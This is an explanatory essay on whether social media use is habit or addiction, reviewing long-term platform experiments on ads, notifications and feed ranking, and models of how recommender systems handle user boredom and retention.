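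Neither of the two main diagnostic manuals, the American DSM-5 and the World Health Organization's ICD-11, includes social media addiction. The DSM-5 does recognize gambling disorder, so an addiction doesn't have to involve a drug. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025), the psychologist Esther Rincón says that scrolling in bed every night is a habit, but that the habit is turning into a need if a night without scrolling leaves the person restless or irritable.

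Estimates of how many people are addicted depend heavily on the questionnaire and the cutoff, because there is no agreed diagnosis. In *Digital Addiction*, 41% of participants often or always had at least one symptom of severe addiction, such as losing sleep because of their phone. *Relationship Between Academic Engagement and Social Media Addiction in Ecuadorian University Students* sorts 1,200 students into three levels, with 4% at the high level and 94% at the medium one. The medium level includes almost everyone, so it doesn't help to identify students with a disorder.

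Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood argued in 2025 that most people who think they are addicted to Instagram just have a habit. In their survey of 380 adult Instagram users in the US, 18% felt somewhat addicted, but only 2% had enough symptoms to be at risk of addiction. Anderson says in Caltech Magazine's *#SoCaltech* that the true share is probably smaller, because a professional would not diagnose everyone at risk. The pair blame news coverage for the gap. NDTV reports that they found more than 4,300 articles from 2021 to 2024 with the phrase "social media addiction" and only about 50 with "social media habit".

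They also think the addiction label does harm. In a second study, with 824 Instagram users, people who first thought about their use as an addiction felt less in control of it and blamed themselves more. If they are right, warnings about addictive feeds could make it harder for people to cut down.

Their samples may miss the people most at risk. Science Media Centre Spain gives the average age as 44, and the psychologist Natalia Martín-María recommends repeating the work with people aged 12 to 30. Rincón says clinicians see very serious cases, including children who are failing at school. People who feel addicted may also have a real problem, even if "addiction" is the wrong word for it. In *Digital Addiction*, the bonus and the limits improved an overall score for addiction and wellbeing two to three times as much for people with above-average signs of addiction as for everyone else.

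Brain scans have not settled whether heavy use weakens or strengthens the urge to return. In 2014 Ofir Turel and colleagues scanned 20 Facebook users while they responded to Facebook symbols. People with more addiction-like symptoms had more activity in brain areas that drive impulses, as in drug addiction. Unlike many people with drug addictions, they showed no sign of weakness in the areas that restrain impulses, but a study this small could easily have missed it.

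Research on reward learning has much larger samples but doesn't test for addiction. *A Computational Reward Learning Account of Social Media Engagement* (Lindström et al., 2021) analyzed more than a million posts by over 4,000 people. Users posted again sooner when likes were coming in at a higher rate, much as rats press a lever more when it delivers more food. This is normal behavior, since all animals learn from rewards. The study also measured posting rather than watching.

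### How a habit outlasts pleasure

Psychologists use "habit" more narrowly than economists do, to mean an automatic response to a familiar cue. Rewards help build the response, but once it is established, the cue can trigger it even if the reward has gone. David Neal, Wood and colleagues demonstrated this in *The Pull of the Past* (2011) by giving cinema visitors either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much stale popcorn as fresh, even though they disliked the stale popcorn. When they watched videos in a meeting room instead, they ate less of it.

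Opening an app can work the same way. Someone who always checks Instagram at the bus stop may take out their phone there long after the app has stopped being fun. They don't need to crave the app, and might not miss it if they left their phone at home. Boredom with the content would not keep them away, because they no longer open the app for enjoyment.

Habits of this kind should be easier to break than addictions, since they depend on the setting. Martín-María mentions turning off notifications and keeping the phone out of sight, but a person with a strong craving would look for the phone anyway. A habit may also cause less damage if it only opens the app, because a bored user can close it after a minute. But the cinema visitors kept eating, and scrolling could continue just as automatically.

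It is hard to say how much phone use is automatic in this sense. Researchers have had trouble creating such habits in the laboratory, and in 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts. The lasting effect of the bonus in *Digital Addiction* might reflect automatic habits, but participants could also have learned that they didn't need the apps or lost touch with people they talked to there. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

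### The minority who escalate

An average can hide people who react in opposite ways. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for roughly a quarter of their participants but more than 100 minutes for 13%. The average is about 48 minutes, so that 13% accounts for over a quarter of excess use. These figures come from the limits people chose, so they would miss overuse by people who don't want to stop.

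Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell over the month. They measured wanting by how sad participants felt at the end of each week's conversations.

| Change over four weeks | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Liked the AI more and wanted it more | 45% |
| Liked it less but wanted it more | 23% |
| Liked it less and wanted it less | 18% |
| Liked it more but wanted it less | 14% |

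The third group behaved as the limit view predicts, and the second as the addiction view predicts. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more ended up in the second group. When the conversations were also about personal and emotional topics, it was one more for every 11. But the researchers counted any rise or fall, so the 23% includes people whose feelings barely changed and is not an estimate of how many became dependent.

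Records of ordinary ChatGPT use show a similar split. Phang and colleagues followed about 6,000 heavy users of its voice mode for up to three months, using software to flag emotional signs such as affection or requests for support. Most users rarely or never showed a given sign. The signs were common among the top tenth of users, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Among people who used voice mode on at least 14 days, the share of conversations with these signs stayed level or fell over time for most, but rose for a small group.

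These records track the tone of the conversations, not the hours people spent on them. The researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or something else in the users' lives caused the rise.

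## What long experiments with ads and notifications show

Large platforms can follow millions of users for a year or more, much longer than researchers can usually pay people to reduce their use. Several of the longest published experiments changed how many ads or notifications people got without changing the content they came for. These experiments include the clearest evidence for the limit view, cases in which users responded badly to more ads or notifications and the company gained by cutting back.

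### How Google measured ads blindness

People who search on Google can learn to skip the ads, which researchers call ads blindness, or become more willing to click on them, which researchers call ads sightedness. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) measured both. It is hard to separate what users have learned from the immediate effect of the ads they see, since people who see twice as many ads will probably click on more of them whatever they have learned.

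Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain how Google solved this:

1. Two random groups get the same page, to check that they behave alike.
2. For about three months, one group gets the usual ads and the other gets a changed version, such as one with more ads.
3. Both groups get the same page again.

Any difference in clicking during the third step must come from what people learned during the second. Suppose the group that had the usual ads now clicks on 30 of every 1,000 ads, while the group that had extra ads clicks on 27. Three months of extra ads would then have made people 10% less likely to click.

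This method produces no result until the three months are over, so Google added a daily comparison. Each day the software picks a new random set of users who normally see the unchanged page and shows them the changed version for that day only. The researchers compare them with people who have had the changed version for weeks. Both groups see the same kind of page that day, so the difference between them again reflects learning.

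When the researchers followed ten changes in this way, people's willingness to click changed fastest at first and then leveled off, much as habituation does. But whether it rose or fell depended on the quality of the ads people had seen, meaning how relevant the ads were and how good the pages they linked to were. Good ads made people more willing to click. Users therefore seem to have been learning what Google's ads were worth, since simply tiring of ads would have made them click less on good and bad ones alike.

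The learned effects were often much smaller than the immediate ones. For a number, the best source is Meta. Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods*, cite an internal Meta estimate that 1% more ads lowers the share of ads people click by about 0.2%. If that holds for larger changes, doubling the number of ads multiplies the click rate by:

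2^(−0.2) ≈ 0.87

People would click on each ad 13% less often, but total clicks would still rise by 74%. Meta's analysts thought some of the drop might come from ads appearing lower on the page. Blindness of this size reduces the profit from extra ads but doesn't eliminate it.

Google found stronger effects on phones. It cut the number of ads on mobile search by about half over two years and reports that both users and the business benefited. In 2011 it had already changed its ad auction to give more weight to users' satisfaction after clicking. As the commercial argument predicts, users reacted to bad ads, and Google measured the loss and cut back. But Google sells clicks, so it loses money directly when people learn to ignore its ads, whereas a feed company sells attention and still earns money from people who regret the evening they spent on the feed.

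### The same method on a social feed

In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) applied Google's daily comparison to LinkedIn's feed. They varied the minimum gap between ads from three to nine (normally six) and kept about a million members on each setting for roughly three months. Members who got denser ads became less willing to click on them, and members who got sparser ads became more willing. As at Google, these learned changes were much smaller than the immediate ones.

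Denser ads also reduced total interactions with the feed, but the reduction did not measurably grow over the three months. The number of different people who interacted did keep changing, probably because of members who rarely visited. Daily users, who account for much of the activity, quickly settled into a new, stable pattern. This is a problem for the view that habituation limits the damage, because the heaviest users are the most at risk. However, most of the long-term effects were still developing when the researchers wrote up the results, so three months was too short to see where they would end up.

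### Pandora's 21-month experiment

A much longer test ran on Pandora, an internet radio service that interrupts music with ads. From June 2014 to April 2016, Goli, Huang and colleagues assigned almost 35 million listeners to different numbers of ads (*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, 2024). The lightest schedule averaged 2.7 ads an hour and the heaviest 5.0. Each additional ad per hour reduced listening in the final month by about 2%.

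The researchers expressed the response as an elasticity:

elasticity = % change in listening ÷ % change in ads

In the first Pandora experiment, the effect on listening started at about −0.02 and grew to −0.07, leveling off only after 12 to 15 months. A one-month experiment would have missed about two-thirds of it. Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2025) ran a second Pandora experiment with more than seven million users over 18 months. Listening again took more than a year to settle.

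Listeners who got more ads listened only slightly less on the days they used Pandora, and this explains just 18% of the decline in total listening. Another 42% came from people listening on fewer days, and 40% from people who did not listen at all in the final month. This supports the idea that people abandon a product that gets worse, though they may take a year to do it.

The effect tripled over time, however, so habituation can't explain it. If listeners had got used to the ads, the effect would have shrunk. Goli and colleagues suggest that people need time to notice a small change in the number of ads, and that listening is habit-forming. A habit as strong as the one Allcott and colleagues estimated for phone apps would roughly double the effect, which would level off within about five months. Slow noticing, or the gradual discovery of other services, probably explains some of the remaining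 growth.

Even at three times the size, the effect was small. Listeners on the heaviest schedule got 38% more ads per hour than usual and listened 2.9% less in the final month, so Pandora still played them about a third more ads in total. Heavier advertising also led more people to buy the ad-free version for $4.99 a month. A company that looked only at these numbers might well decide to play more ads.

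### Fewer notifications

Cutting notifications can look like a mistake in a short test. *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog post that quotes a team of Meta data scientists, describes an experiment in which Facebook sent some users only a few, highly relevant notifications. Visits fell at first, but the team continued the experiment for a year, and these users gradually came to use Facebook more than those who got the normal number of notifications. The team attributes the increase to people opening the app more often on their own when they were interrupted less.

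The blog gives no figures for the gain, and the account comes from the company itself. Two other experiments found a weaker version of this result. Meta (2022) reports that Instagram used to choose notifications by how likely people were to click on them. When it instead chose them by how much they would change people's behavior, it sent substantially fewer and saw no decline in engagement. *Should I send this notification?* (2022) describes a Twitter system that weighed the long-term value of each notification and also sent significantly fewer without losing engagement.

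Facebook's result is the best example of users' and a platform's interests aligning, since people got fewer notifications and the company got more visits. It is less reassuring about harm. The team says that users were more satisfied, but someone can be pleased to get fewer notifications and still regret the extra time they spend on Facebook. If the harm lies in regretted hours, sending fewer notifications could increase it.

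### Facebook without ads

If irritation with ads drives many people away from Facebook, a version without ads should retain users much better. Since 2013 the company has shown almost no ads to about 0.5% of its users. It picks them at random when they open an account, so most have never seen the feed with ads. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024) found that in a week of March 2022 people with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than people without them. In later data, Goodman and colleagues found that the no-ads group spent 9% more time on Facebook than people with ads, and that a similar group spent 4% more on Instagram.

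Most of that difference seems to come from people spending fewer minutes rather than quitting. Goodman and colleagues counted inactive accounts as well, so if ads had made many people quit, their gap should be clearly larger than the one Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among active users. The two gaps are almost the same, although the comparison is rough because the countries and dates differ.

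Brynjolfsson and colleagues offered 53,166 Facebook users in 13 countries between $5 and $100 to give up the service for a month, with a small chance that the offer was real. The median user without ads wanted $31.95 and the median user with ads $31.04, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers found no detectable difference even among people who had been on Facebook longest, so years of ads had not made the service noticeably less valuable to them. But the survey went only to current users, so it missed anyone the ads had driven away. Five of the seven researchers worked for Meta during the study.

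Goodman and colleagues, who worked for Meta in an antitrust case, reach a different figure from the same holdout. They infer from the lost time that ads cost the average Facebook user the equivalent of $0.68 a day, or $19 over four weeks. The figures may conflict because ads send people elsewhere. Someone who clicks on an ad for shoes and spends ten minutes shopping has left Facebook without being annoyed by the ad. If so, even the 9% overstates how much people mind ads.

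In June 2023 Facebook removed some people from the holdout. Those who began to see the normal number of ads cut their time by 6.9%, and those who got 39% of the normal number cut it by 2.3%. The full response took a few weeks to develop, much less time than at Pandora. However, the researchers followed people for only about three months, and they measured time only among those who logged in on a given day. This measure would miss people who came on fewer days or stopped coming, which is how most of Pandora's loss happened.

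An experiment that did not depend on Meta's data supports the same conclusion. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, recruited 1,810 American Facebook users who installed a browser extension. Initially, about one in eight items in their feeds was an ad. The extension hid 82% of the ads for one group, who spent only 6% more time on Facebook over six weeks. The effect stayed about as small over 19 weeks, and hiding ads did not change how much money people wanted in exchange for giving up the platform. The extension worked on desktop computers, so participants could still see ads in the phone app, which may have weakened the effect.

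For another group, the extension kept the number of ads the same but replaced them with ads Facebook had chosen for other people. This cut time on the platform by 13% in the long run. Like Google's study, this result suggests that people care about how well ads suit them, not just how many there are. The contrast with the 6% effect of hiding ads may be partly noise, though, because on the researchers' planned index of engagement, hiding ads and swapping them had effects of the same size, 0.03 standard deviations, in opposite directions.

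These small responses weaken the argument that fear of losing users restrains companies. Goodman and colleagues calculate that Meta would show seven to ten times as many ads as it does if extra ads sold at the same price and users had no influence on one another. They attribute the lower number largely to additional ads being less relevant, earning less and getting fewer clicks. Meta also estimates that the effect of ads on total time is 50% larger than experiments on individuals suggest, because when one person uses Facebook less, their friends have less reason to be there. This gives Meta a reason to limit ads that would not apply to a feed made for one viewer.

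### Ignoring an irritant and tiring of a reward

When people get used to ads, they become more likely to stay, whereas boredom with the content makes them more likely to leave. Suppose a viewer's evening on a feed is worth:

value = enjoyment of the clips − annoyance from the ads

At first the clips are worth 10 to the viewer and the ads take away 3, so the feed is worth 7, compared with 6 for reading a book. The feed's value rises to 8.5 if the ads become half as annoying, which gives the viewer more reason to stay, but it falls to 2 if the clips become half as enjoyable, and the viewer then picks up the book.

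The view that habituation limits the damage depends on people tiring of the clips, and ads blindness isn't evidence that they do. Ads blindness may even count against the view, because it shows one way habituation can keep people on a feed. For example, someone put off at first by the odd hands and rubbery movements in AI videos might stop noticing them after a month and watch more.

Notifications interrupt people, but they also suggest there is something worth seeing. If most of them lead to nothing interesting, people have good reason to ignore the rest. The same could happen with a feed that pads good clips with mediocre ones. Google's users learned from the quality of past ads whether the next one was worth a click, and viewers could similarly learn whether a feed is worth opening. A company that filled its feed with low-quality AI clips would then lose viewers, while one whose clips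 were consistently good would gain them, however many clips it served.

Goodman and colleagues also tested reduced exposure to the content itself by paying random groups of Android users to cut down on Facebook or Instagram for about four weeks. The Facebook group reduced its use by almost an hour a day. As in *Digital Addiction*, use did not rebound above the comparison group's after the payments stopped. At least for breaks of a few weeks, the evidence on rewarding content is therefore less favorable than the evidence on ads to the view that habituation limits the damage.

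The ad experiments are more informative about mixed feeds, where AI clips appear between posts that people came to see, than about feeds made entirely of AI clips. In a mixed feed, viewers who dislike the clips can scroll past them as they would ads. Facebook's no-ads group suggests that when roughly one item in eight is unwelcome, people cut their time by about a tenth and mostly stay. No one has published a comparable test in which half the items were unwelcome, and time spent could fall much faster at that point. In an all-AI feed, a bored viewer has no friends' posts to scroll on to. Experiments that change how a feed ranks its content come closer to that situation, because they alter what people came for.

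## What long experiments with feed ranking show

If people tire of a feed that ranks posts by predicted engagement, they should eventually use it less than a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first. Platforms have compared the two for years, and people have kept using ranked feeds more. Some kinds of engaging content drive people away, but this can take much longer than a typical test lasts.

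### Ranked and chronological feeds

In *Ranking by Engagement*, the economist Tom Cunningham writes that when companies run such tests, users with ranked feeds "consistently show substantially higher long-run retention" and spend more time on the platform. Individual teams often chase short-run engagement, but Cunningham says company leaders care most about retention and would generally give up a lot of engagement for slightly higher retention.

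*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) grew out of a one-day workshop with 18 experts from industry and academia. Several platforms reported that they had kept some users on a chronological feed for a long time. Those users spent substantially less time on the platform and were less likely to come back, and the gap lasted for months or years. The paper doesn't name these platforms or give their data. The public figures come from leaked documents and a few academic papers.

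| Platform | Length of test | Effect of a mostly chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 10 days | 3% less time, and still falling |
| Facebook, 2020 | 3 months | 20% less time |
| Instagram, 2020 | 3 months | 10% less time |
| Twitter, from 2016 | Several years | About 38% fewer posts seen per day |

The 2020 figures come from a 2023 study by Andrew Guess and colleagues. As in the experiment that paid users to deactivate their accounts, academics worked with Meta. They changed people's feeds around the US presidential election.

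These results are evidence against a simple version of the limit view. If people got bored of engagement-ranked posts faster than of other posts, the chronological feed should have caught up, and on Twitter it had years to do so. But the results only compare one feed with the other. Suppose that after two years, 60% of people with a ranked feed still use the app, compared with 50% of those with a chronological feed. The ranked feed has retained more people, but 40% of its users have still left.

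A chronological feed is also a weak baseline. When Guess and colleagues switched people to one, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, probably because the ranking software had been filtering many of them out. Some people may have spent less time on the platforms because they saw more low-quality posts, or because they soon reached posts they had already seen. The ranked feeds also used rules for quality and variety as well as predictions of engagement. So the experiments show that a modern ranking system as a whole holds people's attention better than a chronological list, but not how long people would tolerate a feed that maximized only engagement.

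### When engaging content drives people away

Facebook came closer to testing that when it removed some quality scores from the ranking formula for a random group of users. These scores rate a post the same way for every viewer, for example by how likely it is to be clickbait. The biggest effect came from no longer penalizing clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show ads. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

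YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. After three weeks people were watching 0.5% less, but by three months watch time had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group. When YouTube began ranking by watch time as well as clicks in 2012, clicks fell at first but retention later improved.

These cases are the best support for the limit view in the research on ranking. People came to use a worse feed less, and a company that waited long enough could see that it was losing them. However, Cunningham and colleagues say that companies typically decide whether to launch a feature after testing it for one to two weeks. Such a short test would probably have favored clickbait on both platforms. Even the holdouts teams use to check their work, which usually last 6 to 12 months, could have missed Facebook's reversal if it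 came in the second year.

The results also provide little evidence about content that people enjoy. A clickbait headline promises more than the article delivers, so readers can learn to distrust the feed, much as Google's users learned to ignore poor ads. Cunningham contrasts clickbait with what platforms call sensitive content, including nudity, bad language and partisan attacks. Sensitive content is also often engaging, but it typically increases retention. When platforms have asked users about it, they have often been disappointed that the answers were fairly positive.

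A company that tracks retention therefore has a commercial reason to remove posts that disappoint people, but not to remove a funny clip that keeps someone up until two in the morning, as long as they come back the next day.

### What users say they want

If people keep scrolling through posts they don't want, their survey answers should differ from their behavior. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come closer to breaking Facebook's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

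Smitha Milli and colleagues tested this on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) by asking people about tweets from their own timelines. People wanted to see the types of political tweets in the engagement-ranked timeline 0.18 standard deviations less than those in the chronological timeline. This fits the self-control view, although someone may dislike reading about a war and still be glad to have read about it. The study compared timelines at a single point in time, so it can't show whether people who disliked these tweets went on to use Twitter less.

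Platforms could rank posts by users' survey answers instead. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual posts, with questions such as whether a post was worth the user's time. Because few people answer, software has to predict what everyone else would say. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explain about 4% of the variation in answers. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models was associated with higher retention, but Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this.

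Users can also change a feed themselves, but on most platforms only a few percent do, and the rest are not necessarily satisfied. An internal Meta document from 2021 describes a setting that hides the number of likes on posts. When people had to turn it on, 0.72% did. When it was on by default, 35% left it on. Roughly a third of people therefore seem to have kept whichever setting they were given, so their inaction is weak evidence of what they wanted.

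### Does ranking affect wellbeing?

Even large changes in ranking have had little measurable effect on how people feel. After its 2018 shift towards posts from friends and family, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and compared them with a group that had kept the old ranking for six months. The two groups did not differ in general wellbeing. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes in ranking typically move broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months.

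The feeds may still be harmful. Quitting Facebook for six weeks improved people's emotional state by only 0.06 standard deviations, so changing the order of posts is unlikely to have a much larger effect on the average user. An average can also hide harm to a vulnerable group. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of diet videos, which may be fine for most people but not for someone with an eating disorder.

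### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Outside researchers can't change a platform's ranking, but in 2023 X let its users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They randomly assigned active American users to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About three-quarters of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the ranked feed before the experiment.

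Among X users who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked feed raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. About 82% of those who switched used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Many of these users had probably chosen the chronological feed, since it is not X's default, but they still engaged more with the ranked one.

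Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one lowered engagement by only 0.06 standard deviations, which could be chance. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the ranked feed has a lasting effect. It led people to follow new accounts, especially those of conservative activists, and people who already followed such accounts kept seeing their posts after switching to the chronological feed. Political opinions also became more conservative among people who switched the algorithm on, but did not shift back among those who switched it off. The researchers infer the lasting effect from this asymmetry.

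Habituation may also explain the difference in engagement. The ranked feed was new to many of those who switched to it, whereas long-time users may have got used to it and so missed it less. The results don't show which explanation is right. People who prefer a chronological feed may also react differently to ranking, and the difference between the two effects is small enough that it could be due to chance. Neither switch had a significant effect on wellbeing.

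### Reranking three platforms for six months

A browser extension lets researchers rearrange a feed before the user sees it. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used one on X in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024). For ten days, they showed some people fewer posts hostile to political opponents and showed others more. People who saw fewer visited X 1.49 times a day, compared with 1.53 for their comparison group. Those who saw more visited 1.53 times a day, compared with 1.65 for theirs. Neither these differences nor the changes in time spent were statistically significant.

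The largest independent test ran from September 2024 to February 2025. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, altered the feeds of American desktop users on Facebook, Reddit and X. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the usual ranking or to one of five alternatives:

- moving up posts that show qualities such as curiosity and compassion
- doing the same while moving down insults and outrage
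- replacing political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans
- replacing political posts with ones that should interest both parties
- adding news from reliable sources

The new rankings slightly reduced hostility between the parties, as the researchers intended. The researchers also recorded every minute which site was open on each person's screen. On average, the new rankings reduced time on Facebook by 22 seconds a day and on Reddit by 12 seconds, but increased time on X by 19 seconds.

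The increase in time spent on X suggests that the company's own ranking was not maximizing it. Stray and colleagues conclude that a feed can sometimes become better for society at no cost to the business. As with Facebook's cut in notifications, though, extra time is not clearly good for users. People with the new rankings reported slightly worse experiences on the three platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of this decline came from the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. Users' wellbeing did not change.

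The experiment is weaker evidence about heavy users than its length suggests. The extension reordered only the first few dozen posts each time a page loaded, so anyone who scrolled further saw the platform's own ranking. It also left videos without captions in place and did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. The extension therefore changed the feed least for the kind of use most like a long session on TikTok.

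### Meta's gain of 0.15%

Companies can test ranking on a far larger scale, and they sometimes tell investors about their successes. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), finance chief Susan Li described the company's largest single improvement to the ranking of Reels, Instagram's short videos. The new system based its predictions on more of each person's history and raised the number of Instagram sessions by 0.15%.

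At that rate, someone who opens Instagram ten times a day would open it one extra time about every 67 days. But Instagram has 2 billion daily users, and if all of them opened the app ten times a day, Meta would gain 30 million sessions a day.

TechSpot's *Meta is bragging about how its AI keeps people on Instagram* reported the figure alongside a "sharp increase" in the time people spend there. The transcript supports both statements but connects them less closely. Li said the update had done particularly well on time spent but gave no number. Separately, she said total time on Instagram had grown by at least 10% in a year, largely because of better recommendations. That total includes growth in the number of users, as does Zuckerberg's earlier figure for video.

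Small gains can compound into large ones. If each update multiplies sessions by 1.0015, then after n updates:

total sessions = original sessions × 1.0015ⁿ

It would take 64 such updates to raise sessions by 10%. One a week would raise them by about 8% in a year.

The gains probably add up to less than that. Two updates may both succeed by finding the same good videos for the same people, in which case the second adds little to the first. If a company tests 20 useless changes, one or two may look helpful by chance, and launching those adds to the reported gains but not to actual use. Some gains may also fade as users get used to a change, or reverse, as Facebook's did when it relaxed its rules on clickbait. A long holdout covering all the updates together would measure the real total, but Meta gave no such figure on the call.

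The small gain could also mean that better sorting of existing videos can't add much more, if even the biggest improvement yet to Reels ranking adds only 0.15% to sessions. This is roughly Andrej Karpathy's argument for why generated video would be different. But sessions are an imprecise measure of ranking's effect, because many people open Instagram to answer a message or look at a friend's photo, and better Reels may affect how long they stay more than how often they come.

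### What these tests can miss

Most ranking tests change the feed for only some users. If a platform changed the feed for everyone, creators would start making whatever the new ranking favored, and friends would share different things. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models what would happen if all users got a chronological feed. In the model, users retweeted an average of 1.5 fewer posts each, but engagement rose in about a third of the months studied. The debate also became less divided into separate camps, but only when the model covered the whole network.

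A ranked feed can also affect the chronological feed that researchers compare it with. Milli and colleagues point out that ranking by engagement influences what people post and whom they follow, and both determine what appears in a chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues measured this on X and found that after seven weeks with the ranked feed, people had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds. Comparing the two feeds may therefore understate the effects of years of ranking.

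People who leave are hard to study, although they matter most to the view that habituation limits the damage. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension for the experiment on three platforms, 9,386 kept it for a week and 5,294 still had it in January. Stray and colleagues found no significant difference in dropout between the groups, so the comparison between rankings is probably fair. But it covers only people who were willing to stay in the study, and those who are fed up with social media may well be among the first to drop out.

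A feed can also look more absorbing than it is because users leave. Suppose four people watch for 10, 20, 60 and 90 minutes a day, an average of 45. If the two lightest users get bored and leave, the average rises to 75 minutes, although nobody is watching more. A company that looked only at time per active user would mistake this loss of users for a success.

Few published tests last long enough to detect a slow change. Stray and colleagues think their results had settled by the end, because industry experience suggests that users adjust to a new ranking within about three months. That matches YouTube's experience with tabloid-style videos. But Pandora's listeners took more than a year to react fully to extra ads, and Facebook's users remained more active a month after it relaxed its quality rules. A similar two-year test of an AI-generated feed that began in December 2026 would end in December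 2028.

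## Does optimizing for retention protect users?

Companies can act before bored users leave, either by modeling how people tire of a feed or by training their ranking software on whether people come back. In principle, this strengthens the argument that commercial incentives protect users, because the software can stop showing videos that it predicts will drive people away. Training for retention removes content that disappoints people, but it also lets companies plan around boredom, and it counts people who come back against their own better judgment as successes.

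### Tempting and nourishing items

Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments*, imagine a feed with two kinds of item. "Choc", short for chocolate, gets more engagement right away but lowers engagement later. "Kale" does the opposite. The user's state is a single number, p, which is the balance of Kale over Choc so far, with older items counting for less:

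p after Kale = β × old p + 1

p after Choc = β × old p − 1

Here β, a number between 0 and 1, is how much of the past carries over. Satisfaction with the feed, s, rises from 0 towards 1 as p grows, and it scales the engagement that any item gets:

s = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−τp))

average engagement = s × appeal of the item

The constant τ sets how sharply satisfaction responds. Choc has more appeal than Kale, so a system that optimizes only for the next item always picks Choc.

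In an invented example, β is 0.9, τ is 0.25, Choc has an appeal of 10, and Kale has an appeal of 6. The table shows roughly where a user ends up with different mixtures.

| Share of Choc in the feed | Balance (p) | Satisfaction (s) | Engagement per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0.92 | 5.5 |
| 10% | 8 | 0.88 | 5.6 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| 100% | −10 | 0.08 | 0.8 |

A shortsighted system serves only Choc and gets about a seventh of the engagement it could have had, but the feed that maximizes engagement still contains some Choc. Mladenov and colleagues calculate the long-term value of each choice and find a similar pattern, with Kale better when satisfaction is low and Choc better above some level. A system that plans ahead therefore uses Kale to raise satisfaction, then gives up some of that satisfaction by serving Choc.

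The model describes clickbait well, but it defines Kale only by its effect on later engagement, so a video that makes someone lose an hour of sleep but leaves them more eager to return the next day would count as Kale.

This policy is also hard for software to learn. The effects on satisfaction can build up over 10,000 to 100,000 recommendations, and any single choice makes so little difference that noise hides it. The paper's main result is a way around this. The researchers, who worked at Google, make the system stick with one kind of item for a while, or penalize it for switching, so that the difference grows large enough to measure. They prove that this sacrifices little engagement as long as satisfaction changes slowly.

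### Rotating what a viewer tires of

Choc and Kale affect a user's opinion of the whole feed. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, model satiation with each kind of content separately. A bandit, named after the slot machine, is a problem in which a program repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs. Here the options are kinds of content, and each has its own level of satiation:

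new satiation = γ × (old satiation + 1 if the feed just showed this kind)

enjoyment = b − λ × satiation

The constant b is how enjoyable a kind of content is when fresh, λ is how strongly satiation reduces that enjoyment, and γ is the share of satiation that remains after each step. The full model adds random noise.

Let b be 1, λ 0.4 and γ 0.5. Someone who sees only dog videos enjoys the first at 1, the second at 0.8 and the third at 0.7, and their enjoyment levels off at 0.6. If the feed rotates through K kinds, each kind has time to recover, and its satiation at each showing settles at:

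satiation = γ^K ÷ (1 − γ^K)

The original model doesn't include fatigue with scrolling itself. The last column of the table adds this as a penalty of 0.2, regardless of what is on the screen.

| Kinds in rotation | Satiation | Enjoyment | Enjoyment with scrolling fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

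Five kinds of items are enough to remove almost all of the satiation, but with scrolling fatigue, enjoyment can't rise above 0.8 however many kinds there are, because only a pause removes the fatigue. If the fatigue fades at the same rate as satiation, it halves with each item the viewer skips, and after three skipped items it lowers enjoyment by only 0.025.

A system that maximizes enjoyment of the feed would still not offer the pause. Liu and colleagues note that a system can have the option to recommend nothing, with a value of 0. With five kinds, skipping one item loses 0.79 and recovers only a little over 0.2 in total from all the items that follow. But a pause isn't worth 0 to the viewer. If reading a book is worth 0.85 in the time one item takes, a tired viewer would do better to read, even if the feed had unlimited kinds.

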